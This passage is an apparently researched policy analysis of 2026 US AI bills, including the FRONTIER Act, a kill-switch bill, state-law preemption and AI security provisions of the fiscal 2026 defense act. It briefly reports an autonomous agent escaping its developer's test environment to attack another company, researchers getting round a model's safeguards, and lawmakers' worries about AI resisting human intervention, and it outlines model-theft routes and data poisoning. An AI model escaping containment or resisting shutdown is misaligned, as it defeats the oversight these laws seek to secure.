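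Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A court could impose far less, whereas under S. 2938 $1 million per day is the minimum. State attorneys general who opt in could also bring cases, which would keep some enforcement going if a federal administration had little interest in it.

### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Romney's bill would have let officials prohibit only deployment.

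The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment and lasting up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. It could then ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would require a written finding of fact and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

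Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The company could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

A 45-day wait would cost the hypothetical developer in the previous section about $616 million in revenue from its new model. The maximum fine for defying an order is $10 million per violation per day, which for a single violation is less than the nearly $14 million a day the developer would earn from the model. But willful violation also carries up to ten years in prison, which executives would probably fear more.

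The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than a reader might expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a risk of harm. A model could therefore qualify because the risk exists today, even if any disaster was years away. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the drafters could have removed the doubt by requiring that the harm be near.

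Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The administration had recently improvised by using export controls. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have challenged such controls if the department had imposed them in substantial part to avert a catastrophe.

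### What changed from the June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft was 269 pages long, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Besides oversight of frontier models, it covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill is 74 pages long and keeps only the oversight of frontier models.

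The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte shows that the draft already included licensed verifiers. But the July bill never mentions CAISI, which the draft would have put in charge and given $300 million, and it funds the new under secretary's work only through a registration fee. The sponsors also replaced the draft's $500 million revenue threshold with tiers based on revenue and spending, and cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes.

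The draft protected employees who report wrongdoing, but the bill dropped that protection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that backed S. 2938, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission is a weakness in a law about internal use of models, since a company's own staff are often the only people who know what it is doing.

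The sponsors also changed the clause on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a temporary override in the June draft. The July version covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

*What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collected praise for the bill from across the AI policy world. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan's office chose the quotations, so they aren't a representative sample of opinion, but several of them contain reservations. Bullock, for example, thought that passing such a bill was "a pretty heavy lift".

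### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill is simpler. It would require the most powerful models to have a shutdown mechanism, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to use it or otherwise limit the model. According to Roll Call, the department could act in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so it would have considerable control over when a shutdown is allowed.

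A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million. The larger penalty is twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation and more than the hypothetical developer earns from its model in a day.

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would work poorly together if Congress passed both. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law can authorize an order based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to Section 8. Without such a reference in the Kill Switch Act, a company facing a DHS order during a grave emergency could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to issue it. DHS would have a stronger case in a smaller incident, even though its authority would matter more in a grave one.

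### How the summer's incidents changed the language

In the week before both bills appeared, the AI company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. The agent combined OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and had broken out of OpenAI's testing environment. OpenAI said it had been measuring how well the models could carry out complex cyberattacks.

Sponsors used the episode at once. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin said that a system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". She added that the country needed both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Lieu warned that powerful systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human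 intervention", and Moran wanted to ensure that "humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". These statements are explicitly about AI safety, and two of the three speakers are Republicans.

Trahan's wording shifted over the summer. When she released the June draft, she spoke of threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). In July she said the FRONTIER Act would "protect the public from catastrophic risks" while keeping America competitive. Obernolte also promised to "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States "the global leader in AI".

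The FRONTIER Act has a similar emphasis. It gives the new official a security title but bases its duties on "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control". The bill uses the phrase "national security" only as a reason to keep information confidential. The Kill Switch Act emphasizes security more, since it puts the Department of Homeland Security in charge and has CISA consider which models could advance national-security capabilities.

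The incident probably changed the speeches more than the provisions. The sponsors had been revising the June draft for seven weeks, and a House drafting stamp dates the FRONTIER Act's text to 22 July, too soon for the attack to have shaped most of it. S. 2938 had included loss of control since 2025. The incident gave sponsors a useful example in July. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company is both a loss of control and a cyberattack, so a member worried about either could support the same bill.

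### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

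Unlike the FRONTIER Act's checklist of documents, a duty of care sets a general standard of conduct and leaves someone else, usually a court, to decide afterwards whether a company met it. This standard can cover dangers the drafters did not foresee, but a company cannot know in advance how much care will be enough. It is unclear from accounts of the talks who could sue or what a company would owe for a breach.

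The draft would also have let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how far this power should go or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, and government auditors were one option. The draft would have overridden state AI laws as well.

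Cruz said the aim was to deal with catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. That aim is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, and it would have been easier for Republicans to defend as a security measure.

The White House was an obstacle from the start. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, and in September President Trump said that existing law was enough. The June export controls give that claim some support, since Commerce used them to take two models offline. But the department restricted only foreign users, and the models shut down completely because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans.

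The three senators had published no text by 14 September, and their talks had stalled by the end of the month. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), a 4 December survey of the leading proposals, mentions no bill from them. There is no sign that they introduced one, so the measure does not reach even the "draft" grade.

### The preemption dispute

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws Section 9 is aimed at.

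Supporters of preemption argue that a frontier developer usually offers one model to the whole country, so separate state rules can mean fifty sets of paperwork and let the strictest large state set policy for everyone else. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, supported the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster.

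Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion estimate rests on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and the FRONTIER Act would displace only a small part of them, so it is weak evidence of this bill's effects.

Opponents reply that the states have acted while Congress has not. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" to attack state measures, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House said it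 was "categorically opposed". Some opponents therefore doubt that federal officials want any uniform safety standard.

The more practical objection is that state rules could lapse long before anything replaced them. Section 9 has no delayed start, but the federal duty to publish a framework begins a year after enactment, and verification begins later. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked the sponsors to fix this. The sponsors could do so by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal duty begins.

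Another difficulty is the word "new". The summary plainly treats existing state laws as targets, but a state could argue that an obligation already on its books is not new. Companies and states would probably spend years litigating the question.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said a president "does not have the authority" to eliminate those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Butler is right, companies that want a single national rule need Congress to pass one, which gives them a reason to accept federal duties in exchange.

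### After the November election

The election weakened the industry's position in that bargain. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

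On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state rules. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

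A federal floor would answer the states' main complaint but deny the industry most of what it wanted. Companies would still have to follow California's rules wherever they were stricter, and where state and federal rules differed, someone would have to decide which protected people more. Obernolte's hesitation is understandable, because his sponsorship made the July bill bipartisan, and he and the other sponsors had made a single national standard a large part of their case for it.

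The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, the only step LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. It remains "introduced", as does the Kill Switch Act according to the latest report on its progress. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless they become law first. In early December, AP found no consensus on preemption or on which core ideas could make it into a final bill.

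Democrats will control the committees and the floor schedule in the new Congress, but they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to pass these measures. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. President Trump has so far resisted anything that might slow the industry, and he will be in office throughout that Congress.

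## How did the AI security readiness bill end up in the fiscal 2026 defense act?

While the testing and oversight bills stalled, Congress enacted a provision on protecting advanced AI from theft. It began as the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which House members introduced in June 2025 and senators introduced in November. The House Intelligence Committee adopted nearly all of the House text as one section of its annual Intelligence Authorization Act. Negotiators from the two chambers' intelligence committees then cut that section down, and it became law on 18 December 2025 as Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defense act. The section requires the NSA to write security guidance, but it sets no deadline and imposes no duties on companies.

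### How someone could steal a model

A developer pays for training in chips, electricity and researchers' time. Anyone who copies the resulting weights gets the model without those costs. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection could transfer it in about four and a half hours. The thief can then retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it or see how the thief uses it.

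An adversary that steals a model still needs chips to run it on a large scale. It also can't learn from the weights alone how to build a better model next year, so it would want the developer's training methods too.

The House bill, H.R. 3919, defines "technology theft" broadly enough to cover both. The text in AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and bills, lists four routes:

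- **Cyberattacks.** An outsider breaks into the developer's network.
- **Insiders.** An employee with access copies the files, perhaps for money or under pressure from a foreign government.
- **Side-channel attacks.** A spy works out secrets from physical traces of computing, such as a chip's power use or timing.
- **Public interfaces.** A rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. The imitation is only approximate, but making it requires no break-in.

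An attacker could also get in through a hidden flaw in the chips, software or data centers that developers rely on other companies to supply.

### What the House bill asked for

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would direct the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for defending advanced AI against theft. Republican Darin LaHood introduced the bill on 11 June 2025, and the House sent it to its Intelligence Committee.

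The playbook would cover AI with capabilities that the NSA's director believes would pose "a grave national security threat" if stolen. Like Warner's S. 5061, the bill sets no compute threshold. Its examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in weapons-related science, cyberattacks, persuasion, research, autonomy or self-improvement. Autonomy and self-improvement also appear in bills about loss of control, so H.R. 3919 has a frontier-risk aim, although it would protect dangerous models from theft without restricting their development.

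The playbook would have to:

- identify weak points at advanced AI data centers and developers, especially those that ordinary computer systems don't share
- identify the components and knowledge that would most help a thief
- give strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyberattacks
- identify any level of security that would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI
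- analyze what that involvement would look like, including a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment

The final item is much more ambitious than the bill's title suggests. The NSA would have to consider how a government AI project would vet its staff, protect its weights and counter foreign spies. The bill would not authorize such a project, and it states that identifying those levels of security gives the government no new regulatory power. Congress would still have a written plan if it ever wanted one. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, similarly calls for options that include nationalization.

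To write the playbook, the NSA's director would have to review companies' own safety and security policies, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit facilities where developers build AI. The director would also have to work with a federally funded research center that had already studied how to protect AI models from state actors. The bill would exempt these activities from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires outside groups advising the government to meet in public. The exemption makes sense because companies are unlikely to describe their weaknesses in an open meeting. But the bill would not require companies to attend meetings or let the NSA into their buildings.

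Detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go into a classified annex, but general guidelines would have to be unclassified and suitable for private companies. The director would have to send the House and Senate intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days of enactment and a final report within 270 days, with a public version.

### What Section 6601 kept and dropped

The enacted provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), instead amends the part of the fiscal 2025 intelligence act that deals with the NSA's AI Security Center. It adds the guidance to an existing list of tasks.

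| | H.R. 3919 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An "AI Security Playbook" | "Security guidance" |
| AI covered | Systems that would pose a grave threat if stolen | "Advanced" AI, with no definition in the section |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced groups | Hostile states only |
| Threat | Theft, defined in detail | Theft, without the definition, and sabotage |
| Weak points | Data centers and developers | AI technologies, their supply chain and their development |
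| Defenses | Detect, prevent and respond | Identify, protect, detect, respond and recover |
| Model weights and insiders | Named | Not named |
| Need for government involvement | Required analysis | Dropped |
| Hypothetical government project | Required analysis | Dropped |
| Work with companies and researchers | The director must engage with them | The director may, if they agree |
| Reports to Congress | Within 90 and 270 days | None |
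| Public version | Required | Optional |
| Duty on companies | None | None |

Section 6601 is broader than the House bill in a few respects. The guidance must address sabotage, so it should help developers stop intruders from secretly altering a model as well as copying it. It must also consider suppliers. The five defensive steps match the functions in NIST's original cybersecurity framework, which many companies already follow. The section also lets the NSA provide computing resources for joint work on "model safety and security", which H.R. 3919 does not mention.

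The cuts matter more. Without the definitions, Section 6601 does not mention autonomous or self-improving AI, so the NSA could concentrate on more familiar security problems. It could also leave out insiders, even though they may already have the access an outside hacker would have to gain.

The publication clause is also weak. The director "shall publish" the guidance, but only to the agencies, researchers and companies that the director considers appropriate, and at "unclassified or classified levels". The NSA could apparently comply by giving a classified document to a handful of companies. H.R. 3919, by contrast, would guarantee guidance that any developer could read.

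### The route through the intelligence bill

The Senate version of the readiness act came too late to be the source of the provision. Republican Todd Young and Democrat Mark Kelly introduced S. 3202 on 19 November 2025, 29 days before Section 6601 became law. By then the House Intelligence Committee had approved the playbook.

The Senate Intelligence Committee had acted first, approving its fiscal 2026 intelligence bill 15 to 2 (ExecutiveGov, *Senate Panel OKs FY 2026 Intelligence Authorization Bill*). The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) reached the Senate calendar in July as S. 2342. The committee's report of the same name (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025) summarizes every section and doesn't mention a playbook. Section 607 instead directed the NSA's AI Security Center to set up a research test bed where it could work on AI security with frontier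 developers and researchers.

The playbook entered the intelligence authorization bill in the House. Committee chairman Rick Crawford introduced the bill, H.R. 5167, on 8 September, and the committee approved an amended version two days later by unanimous consent. Section 411 of the amended version, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), repeats H.R. 3919 almost word for word. The committee doubled the time for the first report to 180 days and extended the deadline for the final one to a year. It added consultation with other agencies, including CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that polices exports. It removed emergency response plans from what the analysis must consider.

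Two of the House bill's leading supporters, Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Josh Gottheimer, sat on the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's official account of the markup, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), lists amendments by author without describing them, so it doesn't show whether Crawford's draft already contained the playbook or another member added it. The committee recorded no separate vote on the playbook. Members split 12 to 14 on a series of Democratic amendments that day, then approved the whole bill without objection.

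The two committees settled the final text in private. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* describes the result as a negotiated agreement that became Division F of the defense act. The table of contents of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists Section 6601 first among that division's AI provisions, and no section there has a title about a test bed.

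Section 6601 appears to combine the two committees' ideas. Its main task comes from the House playbook. The clause on voluntary collaboration and computing resources probably comes from the Senate's plan for the AI Security Center, which would explain why H.R. 3919 has no equivalent. Senator Warner's S. 5061 revived the idea of an NSA test bed the following summer.

S. 3202 may still have influenced the wording. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*, the bill covers supply chains and threats to the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of American AI systems. Section 6601 uses nearly the same language, and H.R. 3919 does not. But Young and Kelly both sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so their bill could have been based on text the negotiators were already discussing. The public record does not show which came first.

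The explanatory statement gives no reason for the cuts. It orders the executive branch to follow "all direction" in both committees' reports, and the House report mentions the two deadlines. That is a weak basis for arguing that the NSA must still meet them, because the House report is only summarizing a section that the negotiators replaced.

The standalone bills, H.R. 3919 and S. 3202, remain "introduced" and will lapse in January 2027, but a much weaker version of their central idea is now law.

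### How much voluntary guidance can do

The best argument for Section 6601 is that a company can't match a foreign intelligence service on its own. A state can recruit an employee, tamper with a supplier's product or spend years inside a network. A developer mainly sees the attacks it detects on its own systems. The NSA watches foreign hackers across many targets, so it can warn a company about a method before anyone uses it against that company. Young said in a press release quoted by FedScoop that America's technological lead "depends on our ability to protect it".

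Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) puts Section 6601 among the provisions with "high potential to accelerate AI security". Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, based this judgment on a preliminary reading six days before the act became law. It also links the section to model reliability and people's ability to shut models down. That overstates the section's scope, because Section 6601 concerns theft and sabotage of AI by hostile states and does not call for tests of whether a model obeys its operators.

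In its discussion of the act's defense provisions, Apollo points out that an attacker who poisons a model's training data could make the model pursue goals its makers never intended. Guidance that prevented such tampering would reduce one risk of losing control of a model, but it would not prevent a loss of control that had other causes.

The case against relying on guidance is mostly about incentives. Developers already want to protect their weights, but they would bear only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a theft would cost a company $2 billion and everyone else another $20 billion, and a security measure costing $300 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft by ten percentage points. The company would save an expected $200 million a year, less than the measure costs, even though the expected benefit to the whole country would be $2.2 billion. A legal requirement or a subsidy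 would change that calculation, unlike an NSA document recommending the measure.

Guidance helps most when a company is willing to pay for better security but doesn't know what to buy, which is most likely to be true of small developers. Congress.wiki, a bill-tracking site, says they would probably benefit from the unclassified playbook in S. 3202 but could miss whatever stays classified. The problem is worse under Section 6601, which doesn't require the NSA to produce an unclassified version.

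Voluntary guidance can also become more demanding later. A federal agency could write it into contracts, an insurer could ask whether a company follows it, or Congress could make it compulsory. Section 6601 does not make any of these steps automatic. Congress has not passed Romney's 2024 bill, which would have made developers meet federal cybersecurity standards for their model weights, or the FRONTIER Act, which would make large developers publish and follow a plan for protecting theirs.

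The NSA was giving advice on AI security before the law required it. FedScoop describes an earlier information sheet on deploying AI systems securely, and joint guidance with the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency and foreign governments on protecting the data AI systems use. Neither document was a response to Section 6601, which came later and focuses on theft and sabotage by hostile states.

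Section 6601 also lets the NSA decide when to produce the new guidance, which makes it harder for Congress to check on the work. Under the House committee's timetable, the agency would have had to deliver a progress report by 16 June 2026 and a final report, with a public version, by 18 December 2026. Because the guidance may be classified, the lack of a public document would not prove that the NSA had written nothing. The intelligence committees can still ask for a briefing, and they could restore the deadlines in a later yearly bill. The Senate committee reported the next such bill, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 20 May 2026.

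## What else did the fiscal 2026 defense act require on advanced AI?

Section 6601, on guarding AI against theft, came from the intelligence committees. Four other sections of the fiscal 2026 defense act, Public Law 119-60, deal with how the Pentagon plans for, assesses and protects advanced AI. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess the AI systems it relies on. Sections 1512 and 1513 cover security. Most of the duties fall on the Secretary of Defense, but Section 1513 also affects companies that sell AI to the Pentagon.

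### The AI Futures Steering Committee

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members include the second-ranking officers of each military service and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. No civilian agency has a guaranteed seat, including the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The Secretary may add people from other parts of the Pentagon and from defense innovation centers.

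The committee must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI, and for reducing its risks
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, such as frontier models, AI agents and new chip designs
- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- study how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders
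- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals
- prepare defenses against an adversary's use of advanced AI, including AGI

The strategy must consider whether people can override an AI system through technical or other controls, which is a loss-of-control issue. But the guardrails must preserve appropriate human decision-making only "to the extent practical", as determined by the Pentagon.

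The phrase "more advanced than any existing" is also awkward. If "existing" refers to December 2025, when the act became law, the policy must cover models released since then. If it refers to whatever exists at any given time, the policy no longer has to cover a system once someone builds it. The strategy does not have this problem, because it covers "advanced or general purpose" AI whether or not it is new.

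The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues think such a committee could force a busy department to plan for AGI, and note that the Pentagon has used similar bodies to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. They also think it could fail, because it has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, which might mean just three or four meetings before the report is due. Its senior members could also hand the work to subordinates with less authority to settle disagreements.

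The eleven months between the report and the committee's end may matter more than the report itself, because the members could use that time to put their policy into practice across the department. Section 1535 does not require them to produce anything else in that period.

### Where the definition of AGI went

The proposal for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" began in the Senate. Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* lists it as Section 1626 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill. Republican Senator Mike Rounds introduced a stand-alone version, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), on 31 July 2025. The defense bill was already public by then, so Rounds's bill was probably a companion to it rather than its source.

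The committee in Rounds's bill has nearly the same members as the one in the enacted section, and the same deadlines and end date, but its tasks differ more. It would have studied little besides AGI and looked at ways to pay for it, such as loans and purchase commitments. The enacted version drops those examples and adds the policy on risk, the study of human override and the quarterly meetings. It also calls for technical guardrails, while Rounds's bill called only for ethical and policy ones.

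The name also changed, and the enacted section doesn't define AGI, though it does define "innovation ecosystem." Rounds's bill counted a system as AGI if it had the "potential" to equal or surpass people at most mental work, and it excluded narrow systems built for specific jobs. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), published the day after lawmakers released the compromise text, used a definition from IBM instead.

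It is unclear why the negotiators removed the definition, but the most likely reason is that they no longer needed it. The definition in Rounds's bill determined what the committee could study, so a disagreement about what counts as AGI would have affected the scope of its work. Once the negotiators had widened the subject to advanced AI in general, that disagreement mattered much less. The old wording was also open to dispute, because a system with the "potential" to match people might already exist.

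Leaving AGI undefined is still a drawback because it lets the Pentagon choose its own definition. A demanding one would make AGI look distant and preparation less urgent, and Congress would then find it harder to argue that the report had failed to address its concerns.

Negotiators dropped AI measures that were more contentious, including the GAIN AI Act on chip sales and preemption of state AI laws. The steering committee imposed nothing on industry and cost little, so opponents had much less to object to.

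### Which systems the Pentagon must assess

Section 1533 also seems to have started in the Senate committee's bill. Maher (2025), in *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI*, reported that the bill would have the Pentagon's AI chief set up a cross-functional team, drawn from several parts of the department.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the team to develop one assessment framework for the AI models the Pentagon uses, including performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the Pentagon might buy, and a process for approving particular uses. Congress also wanted the framework to speed up purchases, since its stated purpose includes enabling "rapid development or procurement".

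The Secretary must then use the framework to assess every "major artificial intelligence system". A system is major only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that is officially high-impact or whose compromise would cause serious harm.
2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or functions such as personnel and administration.

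The last condition excludes almost nothing, so the first two mostly determine what qualifies. A personnel tool with 5,000 users could qualify if a breach would seriously harm the people in its records, but a system that helps 40 analysts choose targets would not, however serious its mistakes. Counting users is a poor way to measure danger, especially for software that acts largely on its own and needs few people to run it.

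The definition also leaves out systems that the Pentagon uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operations. This exclusion would often apply to experiments in the AI "sandboxes" that Section 1534 promotes, isolated computing environments where staff can try new tools. Basumallik and colleagues warn that these exclusions may cover the most advanced and consequential military AI.

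The law requires assessments only for major systems. Some limit is practical, because the Pentagon could not fully assess every small tool, and an experiment cut off from operations can do less harm than a deployed system. The team could also choose to apply its framework to smaller systems, since the framework covers all models in current use. But a threshold based on what a system can do or decide would have been better, with the user count as an alternative way to qualify.

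The section sets no minimum score and no consequences for a poor result, so the Secretary could complete every assessment on time and keep using a system that did badly.

### Slow deadlines for fast-changing models

The framework is due by 1 June 2027, more than 17 months after the act became law, and the assessments by 1 January 2028, over two years after enactment. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the first assessments could easily cover models that already have several successors.

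If a supplier replaced its leading model every four months, the model on sale when the act became law would have had four successors by the framework's deadline and six by the deadline for the assessments. The Pentagon might have updated its system by then, but a test of the old version would provide little information about the new one.

The framework could still be useful, because a good testing method can outlast the models it was designed for and the Pentagon may finish early. The framework must also specify "time periods for validating" models, so the team could require a new test whenever a supplier changes the model a system uses. Another clause calls for procedures to accept assessments by other federal agencies, which could let the Pentagon use CAISI's results on a new model and test only what is specific to military use.

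But working this way is up to the team. The section sets a single deadline for completing the assessments and no schedule for repeating them.

### Security rules for the Pentagon and its suppliers

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect. The policy must address attacks that ordinary computer security may miss, including tampering with a model, extracting it, or hiding instructions in its input. The Secretary also had to review current practice and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to cover unauthorized AI software that staff were using, including models from countries of concern. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee contained a section with the same title as Section 1512.

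U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Pentagon to create security standards for the AI it acquires and then require contractors to follow them. The standards must cover theft, tampering, insider threats, counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. They apply to a system's weights, source code, training data and methods. The contractor rules are more specific about weights and insiders than the NSA's guidance has to be, because Section 6601 mentions neither.

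The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under Section 1512 in its summary, although the statute names them in Section 1513. The difference matters to a company because Section 1512 governs the department's own policy, while Section 1513 leads to contract terms.

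Section 1513 requires protection in proportion to the damage a theft could do. The most capable systems take priority, and the strictest level of protection must be similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. A commercial AI developer could therefore face much tighter limits on who can access its model weights and where it can store them.

The Secretary must put the standards into the Pentagon's procurement rules or "take other similar action". Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* predicts that they will become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks defense contractors' security. The statute calls for that approach "to the maximum extent feasible", so the Pentagon has some room to choose another.

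Unlike voluntary guidance, contracts give a developer a financial reason to spend on security. In the earlier example of model theft, a security measure cost the developer $300 million a year but saved it only $200 million. If a Pentagon contract required the measure and brought in more than $100 million a year in profit, the developer would gain by adopting it. If the developer used the same weights for the Pentagon and its commercial customers, it would probably protect the commercial copies too.

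The rules, however, apply only to companies that work for the Pentagon, and only to systems it has acquired. A developer could therefore leave a more powerful unreleased model less protected, except where it shares code, data or methods with an acquired system. The requirements must also be "narrowly tailored", and the Pentagon might take that to mean they cover only a separate copy of a model that runs on government servers.

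Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the procurement rules. Its only deadline is for a status update to Congress, due on 16 June 2026. The section places no new obligations on contractors until the Pentagon acts.

### What the Pentagon had done by mid-2026

| Due date | Duty | Section | Who must receive the result |
|---|---|---|---|
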